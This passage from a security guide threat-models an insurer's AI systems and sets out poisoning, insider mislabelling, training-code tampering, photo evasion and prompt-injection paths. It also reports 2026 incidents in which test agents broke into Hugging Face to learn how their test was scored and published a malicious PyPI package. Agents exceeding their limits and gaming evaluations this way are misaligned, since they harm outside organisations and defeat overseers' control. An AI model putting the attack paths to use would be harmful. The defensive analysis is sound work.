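The tester then works from the records, checking Systems A, B and C and a few others chosen at random. Each owner must confirm that the entry is correct. Wherever the insurer holds the model file, the hash of the running model must match the record. The owner must also state who can switch the system off and how long that takes. The insurer's one-page incident plan already names who may switch off Systems A, B and C, so their owners only have to time the shutdown. In ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll reveals rampant uncertainty on enterprise landscape* (2026), 56% of respondents did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident. ISACA, a professional association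 that also sells training, polled more than 3,400 people working in areas such as security and audit.

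## Building the threat model

A threat model is a written account of who might attack a system, what they want, what they can reach and how they would proceed. The inventory supplies much of the raw material, because it records who can write to each system's training data and who can query each model. Suppose it took 12 of the 20 working days that the investigator and the developer have between them. That leaves eight days for three threat models. (These figures are invented, as are all the insurer's numbers below.)

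The insurer's investigator and developer should work in the same room, because the investigator knows how fraud rings behave and the developer knows what the training job does with a claim. Cunningham, Sundar and Bergeron (2026), who introduced a MITRE catalogue of fraud techniques, point out that fraud analysts and cyber defenders see different parts of an attack.

### Six steps

1. Draw the data flows, with a box for each group of people, program and store of data, and arrows for what passes between them. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* recommends drawing the system as it really runs, because design documents tend to simplify it.
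2. Mark the trust boundaries, the points where data or control passes between parties or components that the insurer trusts to different degrees.
3. Name the attackers and their goals. "Hackers" is too vague to help anyone choose a control.
4. State what each attacker can see and what each can change.
5. List the attack paths. A path is a series of steps that leads from something the attacker can change to something the attacker wants.
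6. Record the assumptions, and beside each one an event that would make it false.

System A's diagram has eleven boxes. Three are people: claimants, investigators and developers. Three are programs: the claims website, the weekly training job and the scoring service. The other five are stores for past claims, labels, test claims, code and model files. Trust boundaries lie where claimants use the website, where investigators enter labels, where developers change the code and where the training job loads open-source libraries.

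### STRIDE and its adaptations

STRIDE is a list of six classes of threat that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg developed at Microsoft. The analyst goes through the diagram and asks whether each class could occur at each component. All six have a machine learning version:

| Class | Ordinary example | Machine learning example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing (pretending to be someone else) | A thief logs in as an investigator | Someone publishes a model under a trusted company's name |
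| Tampering (changing data or code without permission) | An intruder edits a claimant's bank details | An intruder relabels past claims |
| Repudiation (denying an action) | A claims handler denies approving a payment | An investigator denies labelling a claim "honest" |
| Information disclosure | An intruder downloads medical notes | Queries reveal whose claims were in the training data |
| Denial of service | A flood of requests stops the website | A few inputs take up most of the model's computing time |
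| Elevation of privilege (gaining more access than authorised) | A customer's account gains an administrator's rights | A customer talks System C out of its standing instructions |

Six classes and eleven boxes make 66 questions for System A, not counting the arrows. Many take seconds to answer. For example, a list of labels has no privileges to elevate. But the result is still long, and *TMAP* (2023), which applies STRIDE to industrial devices, names the large number of threats as the method's drawback. Analysts also miss threats. *Advanced Security Threat Modelling for Blockchain-Based FinTech Applications* (2023) cites research that found a moderately low rate of false threats but a moderately high rate of missed ones.

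Several researchers have adapted the method to machine learning. *AegisShield* (2025) describes a version called STRIDE-AI, which Mauri and Damiani published in 2022. In a newer framework of the same name, *STRIDE-AI* (2026), tampering includes statistical contamination of the training data, and elevation of privilege takes the form of jailbreaking, which means prompting a model to bypass its restrictions. The analyst maps the data flows, applies the revised classes at each trust boundary, draws a tree of the steps in each attack and chooses defences by risk score.

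The adaptations don't always agree on how to classify an attack. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) compares some kinds of evasion to elevation of privilege, because the attacker gains control of the model's answer. Someone else might reasonably classify a retouched photo as tampering. The insurer doesn't need to settle this, as long as the attack is on the list.

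### Attacks that use only permitted inputs

A fraudster can attack System A without doing anything that STRIDE's ordinary definitions cover. They log in under their own name, describe their own car and submit the claim through the website. They don't alter anyone else's data or gain extra access. An analyst who works through all 66 questions could still conclude that the claims website is secure.

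Shostack (2020), in *Threat Modeling Thursday*, writes that he would not expect a STRIDE-centred analysis to find evasion by small alterations unless the analysts had special training. He also shows why the diagram matters. A companion document to Microsoft's guidance describes an attacker who adds noise to an X-ray image without needing special privileges. Shostack objects that the attacker would need permission to write the altered image back into the hospital's store. An attacker on System B needs no such permission, because customers take their own photos and can retouch them before uploading them in the normal way.

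The simplest remedy is to also ask, at every trust boundary, what somebody could achieve by sending only what the insurer allows. Marshall and colleagues note that many attacks on AI begin with legitimate access to a model's query interface. Two of their review questions fit System A especially well. The first is whether the model trains on user inputs, which it does. The second is how the owner would know if the outputs were wrong but caused no errors. The insurer wouldn't know, because it pays low-scoring claims and never looks at them again.

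### Catalogues of attacks and risks

ATLAS, the MITRE catalogue that DoD's guide draws on, groups attack techniques under tactics, which are the attacker's aims at each stage, such as reconnaissance. The insurer can use it to look for attacks that the STRIDE session missed. Each technique has a maturity level, which rises from "feasible" (researchers have made it work in a research or academic setting) through "demonstrated" to "realized". *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a filter that sorts techniques by this level, which helps a small team decide what to read first.

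The catalogue changes quickly, and MITRE now publishes a release every month. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) reports 66 techniques in the autumn 2025 version, and *What is MITRE ATLAS?* (2026), by the security company Expel, gives 101 as of August 2026. Anyone still using the older list would lack at least 35 of these.

Even a current copy of ATLAS is incomplete. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) collected 93 threats from the research literature, ATLAS and a database of AI incidents. It reports several that ATLAS did not cover, including theft of commercial language models through their query interfaces. Some of these gaps may be errors, because a language model extracted the details from the articles, and some may have closed, because MITRE has since added many techniques. ATLAS also can't show where an attack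 would enter the insurer's own systems, so somebody has to check each technique against the diagram.

*An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020), from the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, starts from the design of a system. It divides a generic system into nine components, from raw data in the world to the model's outputs, and lists 78 risks among them. Many of these risks need no attacker. An analyst who looks only for intruders could easily miss a feedback loop, for example, in which a model's output gets back into its training data. This happens when System A learns from claims that its own low scores kept away from investigators.

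In *Threat Model Thursday*, Shostack (2020) calls the 78 risks more of a library than a prompt, and expects that working through them will be longer and more elaborate than a STRIDE session. He finds some of the risks overlap, and suspects the analysis will suit specialists in machine learning security better than general developers or security staff. The analysis also predates assistants like System C.

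MITRE's *Odyssey* report (Winder, Jubinski and colleagues, 2021) is a gentler introduction that assumes little knowledge of machine learning. It begins with the kinds of damage that any software can suffer, then traces each one back to particular attacks and stages of a model's life. Evasion of System A, for example, would count as bypassing a protection mechanism, because the classifier guards the insurer's payments. The report leaves out risk estimation, which depends too much on the setting.

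The main differences are in time and skill. The times are invented estimates for System A.

| Method | Skill needed | Time | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Odyssey* | Very little | A few hours' reading | Preparation |
| STRIDE, with the question about permitted inputs | Knowledge of the system and some machine learning | One day for two people | First pass |
| ATLAS | Enough machine learning to judge which techniques apply | Half a day for two people | Check on the first pass |
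| Berryville analysis | Security and detailed knowledge of how the model was built | Nearly two days for two people | Second pass on models trained in-house |

Spending ten minutes on each of the 78 Berryville risks would take two people 13 hours apiece, together almost half of the eight days. STRIDE with the extra question is the better first pass for the insurer, because its own staff can finish it in a day and the diagram is useful for all the later work. This is a judgement about effort, not a measured result. Once the insurer has more time, the Berryville analysis is worth doing for System A, because the insurer controls all nine components and can fix the problems it finds.

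### System A's three attackers

The investigator and the developer choose three attackers who enter the diagram at different points.

| | Fraudster | Employee who labels claims | Intruder with repository access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants | Payment for false claims | Payment for an accomplice's false claims | Low scores to sell to fraud rings |
| Can see | Which of their own claims the insurer pays or questions | Claim files, scores and labels | Training code, settings and any passwords left in them |
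| Can change | Their own claims | Labels on the cases they handle | The code that the next training job runs |
| Can't reach | Scores, labels or the model | The code or the model file | Claims or labels, unless the code contains a password for them |

**The fraudster** fits one of the attackers that McGraw and colleagues describe, a person whom the algorithm evaluates and who therefore has a reason to manipulate its input. One method is to file different kinds of claims and learn which ones prompt a call from an investigator. This is slow, because each attempt requires an insurance policy and perhaps weeks of waiting, and it reveals little more than whether an investigator calls.

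Poisoning may work better. McGraw and colleagues recommend asking what fraction of the training data an attacker can control. Suppose System A trains on a year of claims, at 2,000 a week, and a ring files 300 small, tidy ones through a single garage. If the garage has only 40 genuine claims a year, the ring's claims make up 0.3% of all the training data but 88% of the data on that garage. The insurer never investigates these claims, so it labels them honest. Some months later, the ring files a large claim with an invoice from the same garage.

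A second factor at login would not prevent any of this. The insurer's first control should be to investigate a random 1% of claims, whatever their score. This adds 20 investigations a week. It has a 95% chance of picking at least one of the ring's 300 claims, although the investigator still has to recognise it as false. The sample also gives System A some low-scoring claims with human-checked labels. The insurer should also stop treating claims it has not investigated as proven honest, and keep scores hidden from claimants.

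**The employee** has permission to do almost everything the attack requires. They label an accomplice's false claim as honest, so the insurer pays it and next week's model learns to classify similar claims as honest. If the same employee labels the test claims, the test will contain the same false labels and the model will appear to be working. McGraw and colleagues warn that poisoning is a good way for an insider to avoid detection because it can be very hard to spot.

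The first control is to have another investigator label a random sample of cases without seeing the original label. Every test claim should get two labels. The insurer should also assign cases at random, so that nobody can choose an accomplice's case, and log who enters or changes each label.

**The intruder** has stolen a developer's password. They add a line to the training code that skips any claim labelled "fraud" from one garage. The training job runs at the weekend and produces a new model, which goes into service on Monday. The job also writes the new model's hash into the inventory, so a later integrity check will pass because the running file is the one that the altered code produced.

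Defense against this attacker should start with ordinary security. Developers should use a second factor at login, have another developer approve every change to the training code, and keep passwords out of the repository. The training job's account should be able to read labels but not edit them.

The infrastructure engineer's eight weeks of baseline controls will therefore address much of the intruder's path but little of the other two. Addressing those depends on changing how the claims department works, which the security budget may not fund.

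### Downloaded and hosted models

For System B, a trust boundary runs between the insurer and the model's publisher. The insurer can't inspect anything on the publisher's side, so it can only decide whether to accept the file. McGraw and colleagues list both a backdoored base model and evasion attacks practised on the public copy as risks of building on somebody else's model.

The insurer had left the limit on requests provisional. Even a strict limit won't stop a customer who practises at home, because they may send System B only one photo. The insurer can therefore set the limit to prevent floods of requests and slow down extraction, and rely on the claims handler who reviews each estimate to catch a retouched door.

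System C sends every customer's question to the supplier. The list of assumptions should note that the supplier might replace the model without notice. A less obvious boundary lies inside the insurer's own software, at the step that joins the standing instructions, the policy documents and the customer's question into one text. Microsoft treats this step as a security boundary because of the risk of prompt injection, so System C should read only documents that a few named employees can edit. Microsoft also recommends deciding what a system must never do, which for System C might include promising that a claim will be paid.

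### Common failures

Foundjem and colleagues distinguish full, partial and no knowledge of the model, and the threat model should state which applies to each attacker. Some teams assume full knowledge throughout, as researchers often do because a defence that survives such an attacker should survive weaker ones. With that assumption, the insurer would worry about a fraudster who calculates the perfect claim from System A's parameters, and might adopt adversarial training before checking any labels. Assuming no knowledge would be just as bad for System B, because anyone can download its base model.

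Others draw the network and leave out the data. If an investigator enters a false label, a network diagram shows only an authorised employee using an encrypted connection to an approved server. *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) notes that attackers can also compromise a model through its training data, its training process or the way its developers validate it. Marshall and colleagues tell analysts to change how they view trust boundaries, and to assume that an attacker has compromised both the training data and whoever provides it. Shostack is puzzled by the word "change", because a complete diagram would already include those boundaries. He is right in principle, but many diagrams are incomplete.

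The most common failure is probably to write the threat model once and never revisit it. System A retrains 52 times a year, too often for people to meet and review the threat model each time. The training job can instead compare its data sources, and the list of people who can write to them, with those in the threat model, and stop if they differ. A person needs to review new integrations. For example, if the insurer starts feeding System B's damage estimates into System A, a retouched photo could change a fraud score as well as a repair bill, and neither of the existing threat models would include that path.

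### The exit test

A colleague who had no part in the work picks one of last month's claims and uses the logs to trace it from the website to the model that trained on it. Every person, program and data store that handled the claim must appear on the diagram. The colleague then traces one photo through System B and one customer's question through System C in the same way.

Next, the tester draws ten ATLAS techniques at random. For each system, the team must show which attack path covers each technique or explain why the technique doesn't apply. Every path on the list needs either a first control with a named owner or the name of the person who decided to leave the path open. Every assumption needs an event that would trigger a review.

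Finally, the tester gives a claims handler 20 minutes to think of a way to cheat System A. If the handler comes up with a workable path that isn't on the list, the team adds it and tries again with somebody else. The threat model passes when two people in a row find nothing new.

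## Which attacks have been seen in practice

The insurer's list of attack paths doesn't show which ones attackers are likely to use. Published attacks are a poor guide, because researchers earn credit for showing that an attack is possible, even if it takes more work than criminals would do for the money. Evidence from outside the laboratory is thin, and consists mainly of surveys of people who build these systems, a few collections of incidents and some recent break-ins.

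### What practitioners report

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (2020), asking which attack would hurt each organisation most. Ten chose poisoning, six chose model stealing and two chose adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to evade a model. Nobody chose the machine learning supply chain or software dependencies. The interviewers thought poisoning might have ranked first because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post abuse in 2016. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer about tools, 22 said they lacked the right ones to secure their models. The study records what organisations feared in 2020 and how ready they were, but doesn't count attacks.

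Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, did ask about attacks. They surveyed 139 practitioners, of whom 24 (17.3%) said that somebody had got round their AI systems. Most of the descriptions had little to do with machine learning:

| What the practitioner described | Replies |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Data breach | 6 |
| Other ordinary attacks, such as hijacking computers to mine cryptocurrency | 4 |
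| Nothing specific enough to classify | 9 |

Two of the three evasion reports concerned autonomous vehicles that misread images, and the practitioners doubted that anyone had caused this on purpose. In one of the poisoning reports, staff who labeled training data at a partner company felt threatened by automation and either stalled or sabotaged the work. They resemble the insurer's second attacker, the employee who labels claims.

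Only five of 139 people (3.6%) described an attack on machine learning. Even with a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 1.5% to 8%, and Grosse and colleagues instead recruited through their own contacts and online communities. They also asked whether an attack had ever happened, so 3.6% can't be used as a yearly rate in a risk assessment.

A later survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023), instead measured opportunities for attack by asking 271 practitioners what outsiders could access in one of their systems.

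| Situation | Share of practitioners |
|---|---|
| Outsiders can submit inputs and have the model itself (white-box evasion) | 4.1% |
| Outsiders can submit inputs but don't have the model (black-box evasion) | 34.6% |
| Outsiders can reach the training data | 6.6% |
| The team fine-tunes somebody else's model | 48.1% |

Many research papers assume that attackers have more access than practitioners' systems allow. In most of the poisoning papers that the survey used for comparison, attackers altered 10% to 30% of the training data, which few of the practitioners' systems would allow. Several black-box evasion attacks needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of practitioners reported a limit in that range. Practitioners more often reported a limit below 100 queries or no limit.

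A small share of the data can still be enough if it is concentrated, like the invented fraud ring's claims through one garage.

Practitioners can also report only the access they know about. About 17% of those who said outsiders could not access their training data took more than half of that data from public sources. System A's developer might make a similar mistake and answer "no access" because nobody outside the company can open the database, even though claimants write much of its contents.

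Neither survey provides much evidence about System C. Their questions concern poisoning, evasion, model stealing and attacks on privacy, and the researchers finished collecting answers by July 2023, when few organisations had assistants like System C. Newer work has not filled the gap. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) is modelled on Kumar and colleagues' interviews, but its hypotheses are about concern, training and security policies, and it was not designed to estimate how often attacks happen.

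### Collections of incidents

*When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) combines earlier and new reports into a database of 32 AI security incidents. Many happened because the organisation had not followed established security or privacy practice. For direct attacks on AI, the paper suggests access control as a partial remedy and notes that there is little research on what else works.

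ATLAS, which the insurer used to check its threat models, also includes case studies. To use them as evidence of how likely attacks are, a reader has to separate the crimes from the demonstrations. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) did this for eight cases, most of them from ATLAS. It left out cases that no other source described in detail, and cases in which people did everything by hand, such as Tay, the incident that may have made poisoning the leading fear.

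Sorted by the way in, the eight cases look like this:

| Way in | Cases |
|---|---|
| Altered input | Malware with harmless text added to get past an antivirus product; evasion of a spam filter; a theft of government tax money; a hat with a printed pattern that defeats face recognition |
| Copying a service's outputs | A translation model; search results |
| Extracting information from a model | A speaker-verification system |
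| Badly configured server | A facial recognition company's training data and code |

The paper's summary classifies the hat and exposed-server cases as poisoning, but neither involved changing training data. Without them, the sample contains no poisoning cases. None of the eight cases appears to have started with a malicious package or a tampered model file.

At least four of the eight cases were not crimes. Academics designed the hat and copied the translation model. In the antivirus and server cases, outsiders found the weakness and told the company. The tax theft was a crime, and cases like it should count most when an insurer estimates how often people cheat a classifier for money.

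Eight cases from 2023 are too few to support a percentage, and MITRE has added to ATLAS since. The insurer could repeat the exercise on the current catalogue in an afternoon by noting who carried out each attack, what access they needed first and what the victim lost. Even a complete count would underestimate how often attackers use stolen passwords. If an intruder uses one to copy a training set, the victim will probably record an ordinary data breach, and the case may never reach a catalogue of attacks on AI.

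### Do attackers compute gradients?

Many evasion attacks in the research literature choose which pixels to alter by using gradients, which measure how much a model's output changes when each part of its input changes slightly. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson et al., 2023) argues that people who attack systems for a living have easier methods.

Researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or the use of gradients. A cybersecurity company then gave them about 9,000 web pages from July 2022 that a commercial phishing detector had been uncertain about and the company's experts had to judge by hand. The vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found tricks that phishers have used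 for decades.

In a 2021 contest, competitors had to get phishing pages past a detector they could not inspect, using as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. However, the winners were the last to submit, while the third-placed team was the first. Apruzzese and colleagues use this to argue that counting queries is a poor measure of the effort an attack takes, because it leaves out people's time.

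Another of their cases is Facebook's spam detection, which has several layers that each combine machine learning with other techniques. The first layers block bulk activity, including repeated queries meant to probe the system, so relatively few events reach the deep learning model at the bottom. A spammer has to get past every layer and doesn't get immediate feedback. An attack that works on a single model in a laboratory may therefore fail against a whole system. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* found that attacks on image classifiers offered as cloud services worked less well than earlier papers had reported, partly because of common mistakes in how researchers tested them. Those papers had reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries.

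In the case of System B, a customer who wants a bigger payment could download the base model, compute gradients and add an invisible pattern to a photo of a scratched door. They could also photograph a worse scratch on another car, which takes about a minute and would probably fool the claims handler too.

### Reasons to doubt the record

The phishing evidence would leave out the best attacks. The company supplied pages on which its detector was unsure, so any page that the detector confidently passed as harmless would not have been included. Apruzzese and colleagues end their presentation by saying that they cannot yet prove their claim.

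Two later papers repeat the claim but rely on earlier evidence for it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats it for systems that detect network intrusions, based on Apruzzese and colleagues. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) write that attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen credentials and supply-chain compromise, based on Apruzzese and colleagues and the 2024 study of 32 incidents. The four papers therefore provide only two confirmations of the claim.

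An attacker also doesn't need gradients to search for a weakness. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could make random changes to a file, keep the one that works best and repeat. The absence of gradients from recorded attacks is therefore a reason to doubt that attackers use them, but evasion itself is very common in spam and phishing.

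Pustozerova and colleagues accept that sophisticated attacks on models are uncommon, but still recommend preparing for them because the damage could be high, particularly when a system can act with little supervision. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected the judgements of 272 experts. One anonymous participant expected frequent substantial security incidents and some severe ones, and considered catastrophe unlikely but plausible. These opinions can't replace missing data, but they show why a low count of attacks shouldn't alone decide whether to prepare. An attack that happens once in 20 years and costs £2 million has the same average yearly cost as one that happens every year and costs £100,000.

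Many victims would never know they had been attacked. Without its random checks, the insurer would have no record of successful evasions of System A, however often they happened. Logs of a slow attack can also be gone before anyone detects it. EU law requires operators of high-risk AI systems to keep logs for at least six months, and Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this may be too short to catch a gradual compromise.

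Public databases have a different bias, toward incidents that outsiders can see. According to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the AI Incident Database contained 1,366 distinct incidents in March 2026, drawn from 5,499 reports. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) explains that journalists, users and researchers submit these incidents, which include discrimination and misinformation as well as security failures. A journalist can see a chatbot's offensive reply, but only the insurer can see that a fraudulent claim received a low fraud score, and it has little reason to announce it. The number of recorded incidents can also rise because more people use AI or newspapers cover it more.

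Frightening figures help companies sell defences, but companies that run AI services benefit when attacks go unreported. Kumar and colleagues worked for a company that sells defences and runs AI services.

### The break-ins of 2026

Two recent incidents involved AI agents, which are language models that carry out a task in many steps and can use tools such as a command line. Neither was a crime in the usual sense or a planned demonstration.

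In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of the test's roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack. It judged that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the test was scored. That aim gave the agents no particular reason to alter the models on the site, but this is only weak evidence that none were altered. If the insurer downloaded System B's base model before the break-in, its copy is unaffected. If it downloaded the model later, it should check the file against a hash recorded before the break-in and stored off the site, because an intruder who can replace a file may also be able to replace the hash beside it.

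In the other incident, Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026, Anthropic's models breached three real organisations during badly configured security tests. One model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which Python developers install libraries, and the package ran on 15 systems. System A's weekly training job loads open-source libraries, so it would be exposed to the same kind of attack whether a person or an agent wrote the package.

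In both cases the attackers got into ordinary computer systems without needing to fool a classifier. The incidents still complicate Apruzzese and colleagues' argument, which depends on the cost of skilled labour. If agents can do that work, elaborate attacks on models become cheaper, but so does stealing passwords, and criminals may continue to prefer that.

Pustozerova and colleagues cite both incidents as cases of agents exceeding their intended limits, which they distinguish from attacks on agents. For attacks, they list weaknesses in commercial assistants that have 2025 and 2026 entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, including two in Microsoft's Copilot products. An entry means that somebody found a weakness, whether or not anyone was harmed by it. Even so, the insurer has more reason to worry about System C than the older surveys suggest.

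### What this means for the order of work

Ordinary security measures have the most support from the recorded attacks. In the 2022 survey, breaches and hijacked computers outnumbered attacks on models. Poor basic security practice contributed to many of the 32 incidents, and the 2026 attacks targeted a package and a website. These findings support the insurer's decision to spend eight weeks on baseline controls. They also suggest that the training job's libraries need more attention than the organisations interviewed in 2020 would have given them.

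Defending against crude deception through permitted inputs should come next, since phishers, spammers and at least one group of tax thieves have used it. For System A, that means defending against fraudsters who learn what an honest claim looks like. The evidence on poisoning is much weaker, but the sabotaged labels justify having a second investigator check a sample, which costs little. No recorded attack justifies paying for a defence against customers who compute gradients before dealing with those who submit photos of the wrong car.

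The insurer can also start collecting better evidence than any of these studies provide. Its random check of 1% of claims would cover about 1,040 of the 104,000 that arrive in a year (invented figures, as before). If investigators found no fraud that System A had missed, the insurer could be 95% confident that the true rate of missed fraud was below about 3 in 1,040, or 0.3%, provided that investigators recognise fraud when they see it. Over a year, that rate would amount to about 300 claims, the number the fraud ring filed. A clean result would therefore rule out widespread evasion, but not a single ring of that size spreading its claims over the year.

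## Ranking the risks and setting the phases

The insurer now has a list of attack paths, a first control for most of them and some idea of which attacks criminals use. It can't pay for every control, so it has to compare them on one scale. The simplest scale is money saved per week of work.

### Savings per week of work

For each control, the insurer estimates four quantities: the chance that the attack succeeds within a year (*p*), the loss if it does (*L*), the share of the risk that the control would remove (*r*), and the person-weeks needed to put the control in place (*w*). The yearly saving for each week of work is then:

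*p* × *L* × *r* / *w*

A malicious model file runs an attacker's code when a program loads it. Suppose the insurer puts the chance of downloading one for System B at 5% a year and the loss at $2,000,000, because the code could steal customers' records. (All the insurer's figures here are invented.) The expected loss is $100,000 a year. A signature check, which confirms that a file is unaltered and comes from an approved source, would take three weeks of work and reduce the expected loss by 80%. That would save $80,000 a year, or about $26,700 a year for each week of work.

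Manipulated photos are much more common but cost less. They have a 50% chance of causing a $200,000 loss in a year, so the expected annual loss is also $100,000. A claims handler already looks at each of System B's estimates, usually briefly. Under the proposed control, an assessor would inspect the car or ask for more photos before the insurer made any large payout. Setting this up would take four weeks and reduce the expected annual loss by 60%, or $15,000 per week of work.

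| Control | Risk | Expected yearly loss | Share removed | Person-weeks | Saving per week of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Malicious model file | $100,000 | 80% | 3 | $26,700 |
| Human review of large payouts | Manipulated photos | $100,000 | 60% | 4 | $15,000 |
| Random claim checks and second labels | Poisoning of System A | $60,000 | 50% | 4 | $7,500 |
| Adversarial training | Manipulated photos | $100,000 | 30% | 20 | $1,500 |

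The figure for adversarial training is too high, because the payout review reduces the same risk. The review leaves only $40,000 of expected loss. Adversarial training would remove 30% of that, saving $12,000 a year, or $600 per week of work. The figure could be even lower if adversarial training mostly stopped photos that assessors would have caught anyway. The insurer should therefore recalculate the whole table each time it picks a control.

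Running costs also reduce the saving. If the assessors' extra time cost $20,000 a year, the review would save $10,000 per week of setup work instead of $15,000. The random checks have a running cost too, because they lead to extra investigations.

The loss is usually the easiest of the four to estimate, because claims and finance staff know roughly what a false claim or a week's outage costs. The engineer who would do the work can estimate the effort. The insurer can measure part of a control's effect by having staff submit 20 staged photos and counting how many the assessors catch. Likelihood is the hardest to estimate. None of the surveys or incident collections gives a yearly rate for malicious model files, so the 5% is little better than a guess. The insurer should record it with a range, perhaps 0.5% to 10%, and the reason for choosing it.

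### Testing the order

If the chance of a malicious model file were 0.5% instead of 5%, the signature check would save only about $2,700 per week of work. The payout review would then go first and the signature check would drop to third. Adversarial training would stay last.

The two leading controls switch order at a likelihood of about 2.8%, where each saves $15,000 per week of work. The developer and the investigator therefore only have to agree on whether the likelihood is above or below 2.8%. If they can't, the savings are close enough that either control can go first.

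Adversarial training's rank depends much less on guesswork. It addresses the same risk as the payout review, so the likelihood and the loss cancel out when the insurer compares the two. Before accounting for any overlap between them, the review saves ten times as much per week of work, whether manipulated photos cost $20,000 or $2 million a year. Even if adversarial training stopped every manipulated photo that got past the review, it would save $40,000 a year for 20 weeks' work, or $2,000 per week of work, which is still less than the signature check saves at its lowest likelihood.

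The two main risks both have an expected loss of $100,000 a year, but a company can usually absorb a $200,000 loss every other year, while a single $2,000,000 loss might close a small company. An organisation that couldn't survive a particular loss should treat that risk early, even if another control has a better figure.

### What the published methods score

Four published methods also turn threats into priorities, but they don't all rank the same thing. RAND's *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) gives advice on controls based on the user's answers to questions about a system. The guide behind the tool lists controls in order of how much risk they could remove. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) ranks attacks. Microsoft asks an organisation to rate each control by what would happen to the business without it. *A Deterministic and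 Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) uses fixed rules to decide how feasible each attack technique is, given the defences in place.

| Method | What it ranks | Basis of the score | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodgson and colleagues | Controls | Weighted sum of the threats each control addresses | Effort |
| Shapira and colleagues | Attacks | Feasibility, published success rates and impact | Choice of controls |
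| Microsoft | Controls | The organisation's own severity ratings | A rule for combining likelihood and impact |
| Huang and colleagues | Attack techniques | Rules about which defences are present | Probability |

None of the scores accounts for effort. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls*, for example, gives a reason for every control but no estimate of the work. It recommends a second factor for logins to cloud data, which might take days to set up, and guards and biometric entry systems for computer rooms, which could take months.

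### Scoring the attacks

In FRAME, the system's owner fills in a questionnaire about one system and one type of attacker. ChatGPT first rewords the questions to suit the system, so the owner needs to know the system but not adversarial machine learning. For System A, the insurer would complete it three times, once each for the fraudster, the employee and the intruder. The calculation then has five steps:

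1. Give each thing that an attack requires, such as access to the training data or feedback from the model, a score between 0 and 1. Multiply these scores, so that a requirement the attacker can't meet at all reduces the risk score to zero.
2. Put the results on a logarithmic scale and stretch them to run from 0 to 1 across all the attacks.
3. Multiply by the success rate that published papers report for similar attacks on similar systems.
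4. Combine the digital and physical versions of the attack.
5. Multiply by the impact, and then by 10 to get a score out of 10.

Suppose that after step 3, retouching a photo on a computer scores 0.5 and sticking something on the car scores 0.4. Combining them gives 1 − (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.7. With an impact of 0.8, the final score is 5.6. The impact formula, as printed, multiplies together one minus the severity of each kind of harm, which would give worse attacks lower scores. The paper's text describes the opposite, so the formula should presumably be one minus that product.

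Shapira and colleagues tested FRAME on six systems that different organisations use, including a malware classifier for email and a model that scores product reviews for an online shop. An attacker could pose as one of the shop's customers and submit reviews, much as a fraudster can submit claims to the insurer. For the shop, two kinds of evasion scored highest, at 5.98 and 5.59, while model extraction and attacks that slow the model down all scored below 3. The shop's developers agreed, partly because they thought somebody would soon notice a slowdown.

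Three experts in adversarial machine learning also rated the rankings for accuracy, giving them an average of 9 out of 10 across the six systems. But they discussed each ranking as a group, and people tend to accept a plausible list when they are shown one. The test would have been stronger if the experts had made their own rankings before seeing these. The ratings also don't show whether the highest-scoring attacks are the ones that happen.

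A language model extracted the success rates in step 3 from academic papers. When the researchers checked 50 records by hand, the average accuracy was 0.8. A larger problem is that published success rates mostly describe laboratory attacks, not attacks on whole systems. The questionnaire also has no question about how many queries an attack needs, although the experts recommended adding one.

Step 2 makes it hard for an organisation to compare scores across several systems. As the formula is written, the easiest attack on any system gets a feasibility of 1, however well the owner has protected that system. Shapira and colleagues suggest merging the rankings for several models into one list, but a score of 6 may not mean the same level of risk for System A as for System B. It is safer to use the scores to compare attacks on the same system.

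FRAME can also rescore an attack after the owner adds adversarial training. In the shop's case, the researchers multiplied the evasion score of 5.98 by 0.3, the attack's success rate against models with such training, which lowered the score to about 1.8. However, the original score already includes a success rate. If adversarial training cut an attack's success rate from 60% to 30%, the score should halve, but this calculation would reduce it by 70%. An insurer that copied the method could easily overestimate the benefit of adversarial training.

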